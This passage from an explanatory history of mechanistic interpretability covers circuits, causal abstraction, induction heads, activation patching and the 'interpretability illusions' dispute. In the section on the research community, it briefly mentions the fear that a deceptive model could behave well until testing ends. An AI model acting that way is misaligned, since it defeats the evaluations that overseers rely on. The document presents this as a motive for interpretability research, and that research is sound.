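Both methods describe what a neuron responds to, but they don't explain how the network computes that response from earlier neurons. The Circuits researchers thought they had gone further on this point. *Visualizing Weights* acknowledges that people often displayed the first layer of weights in vision models, and that some had worked through toy networks by hand. It claims as new only the mapping of weights between hidden layers to meaningful algorithms, and it qualifies that claim with "to the best of our knowledge".

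The claim that the approach was new is more convincing for vision than for neural networks in general. Lakretz and colleagues had already used connection weights in their 2019 study of an LSTM, but they covered only a few units, whereas the Circuits team hoped to explain a whole network. Saphra and Wiegreffe likewise describe the approach as new within computer vision, but as a continuation of existing work when applied to language models.

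### The reverse-engineering definition

Olah and several colleagues from OpenAI later moved to Anthropic, where they turned to language models. In December 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues) gave the first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability: "attempting to reverse engineer the detailed computations performed by transformers". The paper compared this to a programmer trying to turn a complicated binary back into readable source code.

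A binary is the form of a program that a computer runs. A programmer writes source code with meaningful names such as "price" and "tax", and a compiler translates it into machine instructions that usually lack those names. Someone who has only the binary must work out what each memory location stands for and what the instructions do with it. *Visualizing Weights* had used the same comparison ten months earlier. In his 2022 note, Olah compared a network's weights to the binary, its architecture to the processor that runs it, its activations to the contents of memory, and its neurons or feature directions to variables.

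The comparison with reverse engineering a binary explains why Olah expected the work to be slow and the answers to be long. It is less helpful for judging when the work is finished. A binary was usually compiled from source code, so a reverse engineer can hope to recover something close to that code. Nobody wrote source code for InceptionV1, so there may be no such readable program to recover.

Elhage and colleagues began with transformers that had at most two layers and no MLPs. They rewrote each model's calculation as a sum of separate paths from input to output. In a one-layer model, each attention head's path shows how an earlier token and the current token together change the probability of the next one. In two-layer models, they found heads that work in pairs to continue repeated sequences, which they called induction heads. They had made much less progress with MLPs and described this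 as a major weakness of their work.

Their definition specifies a goal but no methods. A programmer reverse engineering a binary might read the instructions, watch the memory while the program runs, or change a value and see what breaks. In a neural network, these correspond to reading weights, recording activations and making interventions. A study that only trains a probe on activations could reasonably count as a contribution to the goal, even though it provides no causal evidence. The definition also leaves open how much of a network a researcher has to explain and how to check the explanation.

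A definition based on reverse engineering does not rule out gradients either. *Visualizing Weights* computed its multiplied weights by taking gradients through the network, and researchers later returned to gradient-based attribution. Olah had objected to claims about what saliency maps explain, rather than to the tools themselves. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that the term's drift towards any study of internals may have been inevitable, since nobody can reverse engineer a network without first inspecting its parts. In a 2024 post, Olah wrote that the phrase he had introduced for circuits had become "an umbrella term for a variety of other things".

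## The narrow technical sense: causal mechanisms, 2020 to 2024

The goal of reverse engineering a network doesn't specify how to tell a right explanation from a wrong one. The narrow technical sense partly addresses this by drawing on the study of causality. Saphra and Wiegreffe derive the word "mechanistic" from causal mechanisms. They apply the narrow sense to research that discovers the mechanisms behind all or part of a network's transformation of input into output, at the level of its intermediate representations.

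### Causal models and mechanisms

A causal model consists of variables and functions. Each variable that is not an input gets its value from a function of other variables, and that function is a causal mechanism. Here is a causal model for adding three numbers, a, b and c:

S = a + b

output = S + c

With inputs of 1, 2 and 3, S is 3 and the output is 6. An intervention overrides one of the functions. If a researcher sets S to 9, the first function no longer applies but the second still does, so the output becomes 12. Setting the output to 20 would leave S at 3, so the effect runs only one way. Correlations would not reveal this direction, since S and the output tend to rise and fall together.

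A neural network is a causal model. Its activations are the variables, and its weights fix the functions between them. Anyone who has the weights therefore has a complete and exact causal account of the network. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* calls this something of a paradox, because a person could trace every operation and still not know whether the network treats all groups fairly or is safe to deploy. That person would still lack a much smaller causal model, in terms people understand, that accurately describes what the network does.

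In the narrow sense, a mechanistic claim must be causal and must concern something between the input and the output. Behavioural tests fail the second requirement. Changing "key" to "keys" and watching the verb is a causal experiment, since it intervenes on the input, but it treats everything inside the model as a single function. Probing examines the model's internals but supports no causal claim. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) draws nearly the same boundary. It puts behavioural tests, gradient-based attribution and probing for concepts in three separate categories, and reserves "mechanistic" for work that uncovers causal mechanisms from inputs to outputs.

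Researchers usually support such a claim with interventions, but they can also use weights, because weights are part of the functions. The car detector that Olah's team read from the weights of InceptionV1 qualifies for this reason.

### Testing a hypothesis about an adding network

Suppose a trained network adds three numbers, a, b and c, without error. It may first compute S = a + b, store the result somewhere, and then add c, or it may add b and c first. Both methods always give the right answer, so testing inputs and outputs can't show which one the network uses.

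*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* offers a way to do so. The theory of causal abstraction specifies when a simple causal model is a faithful simplification of a more detailed one, and the test works by swapping values between two runs:

1. Run the simple causal model on a base input, (1, 2, 3). S is 3 and the output is 6.
2. Run it on a source input, (4, 5, 6). S is 9 and the output is 15.
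3. Run it on the base input again, but set S to 9. The output is 9 + 3 = 12, which is the prediction.
4. Do the same in the network. Record the activation at the place that supposedly stores S while the network processes the source input, and insert it while the network processes the base input. See whether the output is 12.

The swap is an interchange intervention, another name for activation patching. Patching alone can show that a place matters, because the output changes. The theory adds an exact prediction of the number the output must change to.

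A single successful swap is still weak evidence. In this pair of inputs, each source number is exactly 3 more than the base number, so swapping the sum of any two inputs gives 12. The Stanford researchers use (1, 3, 5) as the base in their own version of the example, and that choice separates the hypotheses:

| What the swapped place stores | Output with base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 6) | Output with base (1, 3, 5) and source (4, 5, 6) |
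|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 14 |
| a + c | 12 | 13 |
| b + c | 12 | 12 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 15 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 9 |

If the network and the causal model agree for every pair of inputs, the place in the network plays the same causal role as S. The researcher then looks for a place that plays the role of c.

The small network from the appendix to *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, in which a probe reads a + b perfectly from a value with no influence on the output, fails this test. On the base input its three intermediate values are 3, 6 and 3, and on the source input they are 9, 15 and 6. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0. Swapping in the first value, which equals S, gives:

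0 × 9 + 1 × 6 + 0 × 3 = 6

The output stays at 6 instead of moving to 12. Swapping the second value changes the output to 15, and swapping the third leaves it at 6. None of the three values plays the role that S has in the hypothesis.

The same paper found a similar gap in BERT, on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Probes succeeded almost everywhere in the model, while interventions succeeded in only a few places. Probes are still useful in this method because there are far too many possible pairings between variables and places in a network to test them all. Stanford AI Lab suggests using probes and attribution methods to choose which pairings to test.

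### Scoring an imperfect match

Large networks rarely match a simple causal model on every swap, so researchers need a score for partial success. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* looked for the largest sets of inputs on which the match was perfect. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) introduced a simpler measure:

interchange intervention accuracy = swaps on which the network's output matches the causal model's ÷ all swaps tested

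That paper's example compares a network that has two true-or-false inputs with a causal model that has two intermediate variables. The network gives the right answer on all four possible inputs. Four bases and four sources make 16 swaps for each variable, or 32 in total, and the network's output matches the causal model's on 26 of them. Its interchange intervention accuracy is therefore 81.25%, which shows that it computes the right answers differently from the causal model. Further training on the swapped cases raised this accuracy to 100% without changing the network's behaviour on ordinary inputs.

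The score needs a baseline because a swap that has no effect still counts as a match whenever the causal model predicts no change. This can happen often with true-or-false outputs, but less often with sums, where most swaps should produce a new number.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) extended the method to variables that a network spreads over many neurons. Instead of swapping whole activations, the researcher swaps only the component along a chosen direction v, a vector of length 1:

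new activation = base activation + (source component along v − base component along v) × v

Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find the direction v, adjusting it until the swaps produce the outputs that the causal model predicts. The search makes the method far more flexible, but it also creates more ways to match those predictions for the wrong reason.

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) generalised the theory and called it a foundation for mechanistic interpretability in its subtitle. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied the method to Alpaca, a chat model. Under the method's rules, a researcher may call an algorithm a faithful interpretation only relative to a stated pairing of the algorithm's variables with places in the network. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) still uses interchange intervention accuracy to test faithfulness,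 and combines several simple causal models to match the network more closely.

### Induction heads on "ABABA"

The mechanism that Saphra and Wiegreffe use to illustrate the narrow sense comes from Anthropic. Elhage and colleagues had found induction heads in small transformers in 2021, and Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, examined them in models of many sizes. Suppose a model has to continue the sequence "ABABA", in which each letter is one token:

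1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and copies information about that token forward. The vectors at positions 2 and 4, where the Bs are, now record that the previous token was A.
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query from the final A, at position 5. The query matches keys that record A as the previous token, so the head attends to positions 2 and 4.
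3. The induction head copies the token it finds at those positions, which raises the score for B as the next token.

Without the previous-token head, the vector at position 2 would represent B but contain nothing about the A before it, so the induction head would have no match to find. This is why one-layer models don't have induction heads. The procedure also works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training, so it is a small algorithm rather than a table of memorised phrases.

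In larger models with MLPs, reading this process from the weights is much harder. Olsson and colleagues therefore define an induction head by what it does on a repeated random sequence of tokens. The head must attend to tokens that followed an earlier copy of the current token, and it must raise the score of the token it attends to. Using random tokens rules out heads that merely copy words likely to fit. But a head in a large model can meet this definition before anyone has traced the earlier heads it relies on.

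The paper's main hypothesis is that induction heads account for most in-context learning, not only the copying of repeated sequences. Olsson and colleagues use "in-context learning" to mean that language models predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, because they have more context to work with. They measure it as the difference in prediction error between the 500th token and the 50th. They propose that some induction heads match similar tokens as well as identical ones. Such a head could help to translate a sentence by finding the earlier word with the same meaning.

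They studied 34 transformers during training and switched off attention heads more than 50,000 times. They also graded their own evidence, and the table gives their grade for the strongest argument in each case:

| Claim | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
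| Induction heads account for most in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Olsson and colleagues grade their evidence for small models as causal largely on the basis of interventions. When they switched off induction heads, in-context learning fell sharply. For large models, they relied more on timing. In-context learning improves abruptly early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and induction heads form in the same period. The researchers acknowledge that something else changing at that time could be responsible. They also intervened on the architecture to change when induction heads could form, and the timing of the improvement shifted accordingly, though changing the architecture may affect more than the heads.

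The account of the copying mechanism in small models meets the narrow definition of mechanistic interpretability, but the claim about most in-context learning in large models did not yet meet it. Olsson and colleagues called their evidence for the second claim preliminary and indirect. A later study, *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?*, describes the evidence that induction heads exist as robust, but notes that researchers knew little about why a model has several of them and how they depend on one another. Induction heads remain a standard example, and Barez and colleagues use them for three case studies in their 2026 survey.

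### Does an explanation have to cover the whole path?

Saphra and Wiegreffe also describe an even narrower definition, which requires a complete causal path from a model's input to its output through its intermediate representations. They associate it with work on causal interpretability, including *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, and write that this definition had not been widely adopted by 2024.

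Induction heads do not meet this stricter standard. Given the input "ABABA", they explain how a model attends from the last A to the earlier Bs. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, a complete account would also have to explain how the model recognises the input as a repeating pattern of two tokens, and how attending to the right place leads it to predict B. The gap is smallest for the two-layer models without MLPs, which Anthropic's researchers thought they could explain almost completely.

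The definition would also exclude most early work, including much of the research for which Olah coined the term. The account of the car detector in InceptionV1 covers a few layers in the middle of the network, starting from windows and wheels rather than pixels and stopping at a neuron rather than a label. Lakretz and colleagues explained how an LSTM stores whether a subject is singular or plural, but this is only the middle of the path from subject to verb.

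There is a good case that requiring a complete causal explanation is too strict. A pharmacologist can explain that aspirin relieves pain by blocking an enzyme, without tracing every event between the tablet and the relief. Olsson and colleagues compare their approach to neuroscience, where researchers learn about part of a brain from its development, injuries and animal experiments. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that complete explanations of complex systems would be burdensome and counterproductive, and that people usually explain an event by its most immediate causes.

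This defence is weaker for neural networks than for brains, because researchers can record every activation in a network and change any of them, so they have less excuse for stopping partway. A complete path also need not be detailed. The model S = a + b, output = S + c covers everything from input to output in two steps without mentioning any neurons. Causal abstraction allows explanations like this, which cover the whole path and are still short enough to understand.

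Some circuit studies have come close to this. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) summarises one of them, Kevin Wang's study of the language model GPT-2 Small. Each sentence in the task introduces two people, as in "When Mary and John went to the store", and then breaks off after a clause such as "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model should continue with "Mary". The proposed algorithm is to find the two names, detect which one occurs twice, and predict the other. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use that signal to attend to the other name and copy it to the end of the sentence.

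Requiring a paper to explain the whole path from input to output is too strict a test of whether it belongs to the field, since a correct account of one step is a causal finding that later work can build on. The requirement is reasonable for a claim to explain the whole path, such as "this is how the model completes the sentence." It does not apply to a narrower claim such as "this head copies the token after an earlier match," which describes only one step.

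### Causes that an intervention can miss

Even a path that runs from input to output may not be the only one. Suppose the adding network stores S = a + b in two places and uses whichever value is larger. With (4, 5, 6) as the base and (1, 2, 3) as the source, setting S to the source's value should give 3 + 6 = 9. But if a researcher swaps only one copy, the other still holds 4 + 5 = 9 and the output stays at 15, so testing each copy separately would suggest that neither affects the output.

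If the two inputs are reversed, so that (1, 2, 3) is the base, swapping either copy raises it to 9. The network uses the larger value and outputs 12, as predicted. The same copy therefore passes the test with the inputs in one order and fails with them in the other. Swapping both copies together gives the predicted output each time, but a researcher has to suspect that there are two copies before trying it.

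Causes in language models can go undetected in a similar way. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by McGrath and others, which found that patching can miss an important component because later components, normally inactive, compensate for the change. An unchanged output after an intervention therefore does not prove that the component plays no part.

Signals spread over several components cause a related problem. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, looked for the signal in GPT-2 Small that marks the position of the repeated name. Swapping activations along one direction in the combined output of layer 8's attention heads gave an interchange intervention accuracy of about 48%. When they searched for a direction in each head separately, accuracy was 0% for every head, so a search that tested one head at a time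 and counted only changed answers would have missed the signal. Heads 6 and 10, which Wang's study had singled out, reached less than 20% together.

### The dispute over interpretability illusions

Makelov and colleagues raised the opposite problem, an intervention that succeeds in a place the model doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x to its output. It computes three intermediate values, x, 0 and x, and the output weights are 0, 2 and 1:

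output = 0 × x + 2 × 0 + 1 × x = x

The first value varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, so they call it disconnected. The second, which they call dormant, could affect the output but is always 0. The input seems to affect the output only through the third.

Take a base of 1 and a source of 5. Swapping the third value changes the output to 5, as it should. Swapping the first value alone changes nothing, and neither does swapping the second. But now swap along the direction halfway between the first and second. The base and source differ along that direction because the first value differs. The swap adds that difference along the whole direction, so it pushes up the second value as well. The three values become 3, 2 and 1, and the output is:

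0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5

The swap has exactly the same effect as replacing the third value, but without changing that value. It works by activating a pathway that is inactive on every normal input.

To see whether this happens in a real model, Makelov and colleagues went back to the sentences about Mary and John. They used distributed alignment search to find one direction in the MLP of layer 8 and another in the residual stream after that layer. Layer 8 lies between the heads that send the position signal and the heads that use it, but Wang's study had found no significant role for its MLP. Each swap came from a sentence with the names in the opposite order and was meant to make the model choose the repeated name, "John", over "Mary".

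They measured how far each swap closed the gap between the two names' scores (100% closes it completely) and how often the model's answer changed:

| What they swapped | Reduction in the gap | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
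| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The MLP has 3,072 activations but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its activations are disconnected from its output. When the researchers removed the disconnected part of the MLP direction, most of the effect disappeared. That part cannot influence the output by itself, so they concluded that the swap had activated a dormant pathway. The same check on the residual-stream direction reduced its effect only to 127.5%, and they accepted that direction as a faithful representation of the position signal. They criticized careless use of the method but thought it worked well when applied in the right place.

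Wu and colleagues, who include developers of the search method, rejected the word "illusion". They argued that activations naturally vary in directions that don't affect later steps, so a valid direction may have a large disconnected part. They tried the same check on the toy network's third value, which Makelov and colleagues had treated as the obviously correct direction. Removing the disconnected part changes its vector from (0, 0, 1) to (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along the new vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so 80% of the effect disappears and the correct direction fails the check.

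This result depends on the length of the vector. The formula for swapping along a direction assumes a length of 1, and removing the disconnected part makes the vector shorter. If it is rescaled to length 1, the three values become 1, 1.6 and 1.8, the output is 5, and the third value passes. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would make the problem worse, but this calculation gives the opposite result. However, the supposedly illusory direction then passes as well, which is a problem for Makelov and colleagues. The toy network's output depends on only one direction, so the two vectors become identical once their disconnected parts are removed and their lengths are equal, and the example can't show whether the check works. Makelov and colleagues describe the example's division into good and illusory directions as artificial, since rotating the coordinates gives the illusory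 direction the role of the third value.

The GPT-2 results don't have this weakness, because the MLP writes 768 numbers rather than one. Here the two groups agree closely on the data but interpret it differently. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got about 70% accuracy in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They regard 4% as a failure to find anything, because GPT-2 completes over 90% of the sentences correctly, and they compare it with the roughly 85% they had obtained on a reasoning task in Alpaca. They also point out that the gap measure can show a large effect when the answer hasn't changed. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the gap closes by about half.

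Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component that closes half the gap is important even if it cannot change the answer alone. This is a fair reply, as the 0% scores for individual attention heads in Wu and colleagues' own experiments illustrate. But it also means that the MLP direction has a real effect, which leaves open whether that effect is part of the model's normal computation.

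Two accounts fit the same numbers. The MLP may play no part in the task until an intervention disturbs it. Or it may contain two signals that carry the position of the name and normally cancel out, so that changing one reveals the other. Makelov and colleagues prefer the first account, though they admit that defining the true explanation is difficult and that other researchers have found whole components that work against each other. They found similar directions after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which suggests that the directions come from the layer's geometry rather than from anything it learned. They also think it unlikely that networks contain many strong signals that cancel almost exactly. The random-weights result is the better argument, and it uses the same reasoning as the test that Adebayo and colleagues had applied to saliency maps.

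Makelov and colleagues also ran a less careful experiment on facts. For a pair of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", they searched the MLPs of a larger GPT-2 model for a direction that would make the model give the other prompt's answer. They found such directions in many layers, and the effect vanished without the disconnected part. Wu and colleagues object that each search used only one pair of facts. A direction fitted to a single pair may only produce the other prompt's answer, and there is no reason to expect it to work on other facts. They recommend training on many examples and testing on new ones.

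Their objection applies to anyone who treats a successful swap of this kind as evidence of where a model stores a fact. Makelov and colleagues had the same worry. They showed that swapping along one direction is closely related to editing facts by making a small change to an MLP's weights. Earlier researchers had been puzzled that these edits worked even in layers where the fact did not seem to be stored. A dormant pathway would explain this. The edit gives the layer a new way to produce "Rome", whether or not the layer ever stored "Paris".

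## The narrow cultural sense: a separate community, 2021 to 2024

By 2024, few people who used the term still had a strict causal definition in mind, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe. Many used it in the narrow cultural sense, to mean the work of a particular group of researchers, most of whom had come to language models from outside NLP. The group had its own forums, training programme and funders.

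### From the Circuits team to a community

The community grew up around the Circuits researchers after they turned from image models to language models in 2021. By then, NLP researchers had been working towards similar goals for about five years, often with similar methods. The newcomers' research on induction heads explained how two attention heads in different layers work together, whereas earlier studies had mostly described heads one at a time. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that this excited NLP researchers too, but argue that the main difference between the two groups was cultural.

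Some of the newcomers had no background in machine learning. Many came because they believed that language models might one day threaten humanity's survival, and that people would be safer if they understood how the models worked. Testing a model's behaviour could miss such a threat, since a deceptive model could behave well until the tests were over.

Neel Nanda, who had worked on Anthropic's 2021 paper about transformer circuits, described two ambitious versions of this hope in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* (2022). "Enumerative safety" would mean understanding every feature in a model and checking them all for signs of undesirable behaviour, such as deception. "Microscope AI" would mean training a superhuman model and then studying what it had learned about the world, without taking the risk of using it. Nanda doubted that the second idea was practical.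 Both plans require a far more complete understanding of a model than a linguist needs to tell whether BERT represents parts of speech.

Until mid-2023, the community shared most of its findings on blogs and forums. The main ones were LessWrong, a discussion site with a long-standing interest in AI risk, and the closely related AI Alignment Forum. Members also talked on Discord and Slack and met at invitation-only workshops, including one at MIT in 2023. They rarely posted formal preprints or submitted papers to conferences. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that many NLP researchers were unaware of the community.

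Since 2021, many people have joined the community through MATS, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, which the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative has supported. Charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, gave millions in grants for mechanistic interpretability, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, who list Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute among the funders. At several elite universities, student societies discussed AI risk and interpretability over meals.

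A student could therefore hear about the field at one of these dinners, train at MATS, win a grant and publish on the Alignment Forum without reading an ACL paper. The popular guides did little to prevent this, because many of them began their account of language-model research in 2021 or 2022, after most of the arguments over probing and attention.

### Whether to publish at all

Members of the alignment community disagreed about whether to publish this research. Opponents feared that a better understanding of neural networks would help companies build more powerful and dangerous ones. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan asked this question in a 2023 forum post, "Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?"

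Others wanted closer contact with universities. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote an anonymous Twitter user who thought Anthropic was making a mistake by not connecting its research to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a signal from few measurements when most of its components are zero. The user thought academics with years of experience in such areas would be far more valuable to Anthropic than people who posted on LessWrong.

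Some evidence from NLP bears on whether interpretability helps developers. In 2024, Mosbach and colleagues asked 138 people in the field how important interpretability and analysis research was to five other areas. The engineering of large language models came last, and 31% of respondents thought the research was not important for it. But the researchers also examined papers from outside interpretability that drew heavily on its most cited work, and over a third proposed new methods. The worry therefore had some basis, though the people building large models seemed to benefit less than most. Neither finding is specifically about the alignment community's research, which could be more or less useful to developers than average.

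### A field set apart by taste

Nanda's glossary defines mechanistic interpretability in technical terms, as reverse engineering the learned weights of neural networks into algorithms that people can understand. Nanda had more trouble explaining how this differed from the rest of interpretability.

He first separated black-box methods, which explain a model's outputs without looking closely at its internals, from white-box methods, which examine its weights and activations. He thought mechanistic interpretability was arguably a branch of white-box work. He said its researchers more often studied one model doing one task in great detail, but he called this description fuzzy and far from universal. He concluded that the field "mostly feels distinct to me" because of its culture, its research taste and the kinds of evidence its members cared about. He also warned that he was biased and knew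 less about interpretability as a whole.

Saphra and Wiegreffe describe this passage as avoiding a strict technical definition. That is slightly unfair, since the glossary starts with a definition, but that definition does little to explain how Nanda sorted individual techniques. He listed probing and saliency maps under "Non-MI Techniques". His list of mechanistic techniques included running a model on many inputs and looking at those that activate a neuron most strongly.

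Both probing and this second technique relate activations to inputs, and neither involves an intervention. The technical senses don't explain why the two were classed differently, since the narrow sense would exclude both and the broad sense would include both. The history of who used each technique explains the division better. The Circuits team had relied on the photographs that most strongly activated each neuron in InceptionV1, while probing was the standard tool of NLP researchers. Nanda called looking at such examples "very simple and dumb" and its evidence weak, and did not claim it was the stronger method. He also introduced the non-mechanistic list as techniques that were "less central" and outside his main expertise, so it is best read as a rough guide.

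### One method, several names

Activation patching is the best-documented case of a method that both communities used. Nanda wrote that the 2022 ROME paper had introduced it. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its first use on neural networks to two papers from 2020, both by NLP researchers. Each version runs a model on two inputs and inserts part of one run into the other, but they differ in what they insert and measure.

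The first of the 2020 papers, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), borrowed its method from medical statistics. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, they take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects their disease. Causal mediation analysis separates the drug's direct effect from its indirect effect through aspirin. The paper treated neurons and attention heads in GPT-2 like the aspirin, as possible routes from input to output.

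Their subject was gender bias. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. To see how much of this change passes through a particular neuron, a researcher can keep "nurse" in the sentence but give the neuron the value it has when the word is "man":

indirect effect = (ratio with only the neuron changed ÷ original ratio) − 1

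The direct effect comes from the opposite experiment, in which the sentence says "man" but the neuron keeps its value for "nurse".

To study attention heads, Vig and colleagues used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which could continue with "was caring" or "was screaming". They replaced the attention weights with those from a version that ended in "he", and measured how the relative probability of the two endings changed. In the smallest standard GPT-2 model, changing ten heads, most of them in the middle layers, had as much effect as changing all 144. They did not find the same pattern in a model with random weights, which suggests it came from training.

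The second paper used the method to test an algorithm. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. If children are holding flowers, they are holding plants, but the reverse need not be true. Negation reverses the direction, so if they are not holding plants, they are not holding flowers. A simple algorithm can solve every case by working out which of the two words is more general, storing the result, and reversing it if the sentences contain "not".

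If BERT works this way, some vector inside it should store the relation between the two words. To test this, Geiger and colleagues took a vector from BERT's run on one pair of sentences and inserted it into the run on another, which they called an interchange intervention. BERT's answer should flip if the two pairs had opposite word relations and stay the same if the relations matched.

They chose one promising location in the third layer and tried all of the roughly seven million pairings of their 2,678 examples. BERT matched the algorithm on every swap within four groups, which contained 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. Groups this large would almost never arise by chance. But the largest covers less than 4% of the examples, and the researchers concluded only that BERT partly implements the algorithm. They had not exhaustively searched for larger groups or tested every place where BERT might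 store the relation. This experiment was the forerunner of the causal abstraction tests described earlier.

Causal tracing, the version in the ROME paper, creates its second run by damaging the input. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to know which parts of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, recall facts such as the location of Seattle's Space Needle. They ran each prompt three times:

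1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Space Needle is in downtown" as usual, and the researchers record all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one vector from the clean run, then measure how much of the right answer's probability returns.

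Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. When Meng and colleagues restored the contributions of MLPs and attention separately, the MLPs had the larger effect at that token, peaking at 6.6 points compared with 1.6 for attention. They proposed that MLPs in the middle layers look up facts about the subject, and that attention in later layers carries the result to the end of the sentence.

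Patching a component changes everything that depends on it, so it can't show which later component used the signal. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) developed path patching to find this out in *Interpretability in the Wild*, which studies how GPT-2 Small completes the sentences about Mary and John, where the right answer is "Mary". Their second input had the same structure but three unrelated names. They took one attention head's output from that run and let it affect only a chosen target, such as the model's final scores or the query of a later head. The signal could reach the target directly or through MLPs, but not through other attention heads.

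When the target was the final scores, patching three heads in layers 9 and 10 greatly reduced the model's preference for "Mary". Patching two other heads increased it, so those heads normally push the model away from the right answer. Wang and colleagues then looked for the heads that influenced the first three, and continued backwards until they had a circuit of 26 heads.

| Name | Run that the researcher changes | What the researcher inserts | What the researcher measures |
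|---|---|---|---|
| Causal mediation analysis | "The nurse said that" | A neuron's value from "The man said that" | Change in the probability of "he" relative to "she" |
| Interchange intervention | One pair of sentences | A vector from another pair | Whether the answer agrees with an algorithm's prediction |
| Causal tracing | A factual prompt with noise on the subject | A vector from the run without noise | How much of the right answer's probability returns |
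| Path patching | "When Mary and John went to the store, …" | A head's output from a sentence with other names, sent only to a chosen target | Change in the difference between the two names' scores |

The choice between versions can matter because, as Nanda pointed out, noise may put a model into a state that never occurs on normal text, with unexpected results. Replacing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "The Colosseum is in" avoids this and keeps everything else about the task the same, but suitable pairs take more effort to find. Nanda also apologised to readers because people often used "causal tracing" and "activation patching" interchangeably. Someone who searched for only one name could easily miss papers that used the other.

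### Who received the credit

The research papers did credit earlier work. Vig and colleagues cited the 2018 experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues corrected an LSTM's activations, and Geiger and colleagues cited both groups. Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing as a use of causal mediation analysis and credited Vig and colleagues' 2020 paper by name. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, co-wrote both that paper and Meng and colleagues' paper. Wang and colleagues, most of whom worked at the alignment organisation Redwood Research, described path patching as a generalisation of the same 2020 method.

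Anyone who followed the ROME paper's references could have found the earlier work, but Nanda's glossary, which he hoped would become a canonical source for newcomers, left out the connection. This was a small mistake in a very long document, but many newcomers learned the field's history from documents like this one. The ROME paper came from academic researchers, including a leading figure in NLP interpretability, so the community was not crediting itself.

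Saphra and Wiegreffe also point out that Nanda classed activation patching as mechanistic but ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) as non-mechanistic, even though he credited the ROME paper with activation patching. This is less contradictory than it sounds, because his ROME entry covers only the paper's method for changing a fact in a model's memory. He listed causal tracing, the paper's method for locating facts, among the mechanistic techniques.

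It is still hard to see why the editing method belongs on the other list. The method treats one weight matrix in an MLP as a store of keys and values, both of which are vectors. The key represents the subject, such as the Space Needle, and the value leads the model to the answer. A researcher finds a value that would produce "Paris" instead of "Seattle", then changes the matrix so that the Space Needle's key retrieves it, while disturbing other facts as little as possible. Meng and colleagues used this to test their theory about where the model stores facts. Changing weights to test a claim about a mechanism is close to the narrow technical sense.

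A successful edit is weak evidence that the researchers had found where the model stored the fact. In one experiment, editing raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy on the chosen facts from 22.2% to 99.8%, but training one layer further on each fact achieved 99.6%. A better reason to exclude the method would be that people mainly use it to change models, not to understand them. Nanda may have had this in mind, but he does not say so in the glossary.

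### The complaints of 2023

The overlap became harder to ignore when the newcomers began publishing at academic conferences. Several NLP researchers complained on Twitter in 2023, and Saphra and Wiegreffe collected their posts.

Belinkov was responding to a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others on reading and controlling language models through their internal representations. He called it important but regretted that it did not engage with a large body of work from the previous five years. Shauli Ravfogel, a co-author of *Amnesic Probing*, commented on a post that used an autoencoder. He thought earlier researchers had already published many of its claims, apart from the autoencoder, and called this "not atypical". Michael Saxon criticised people who studied large language models without meaningfully engaging with the ACL literature. Jacob Andreas joked that it was "that time of the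 year when we reinvent probing again".

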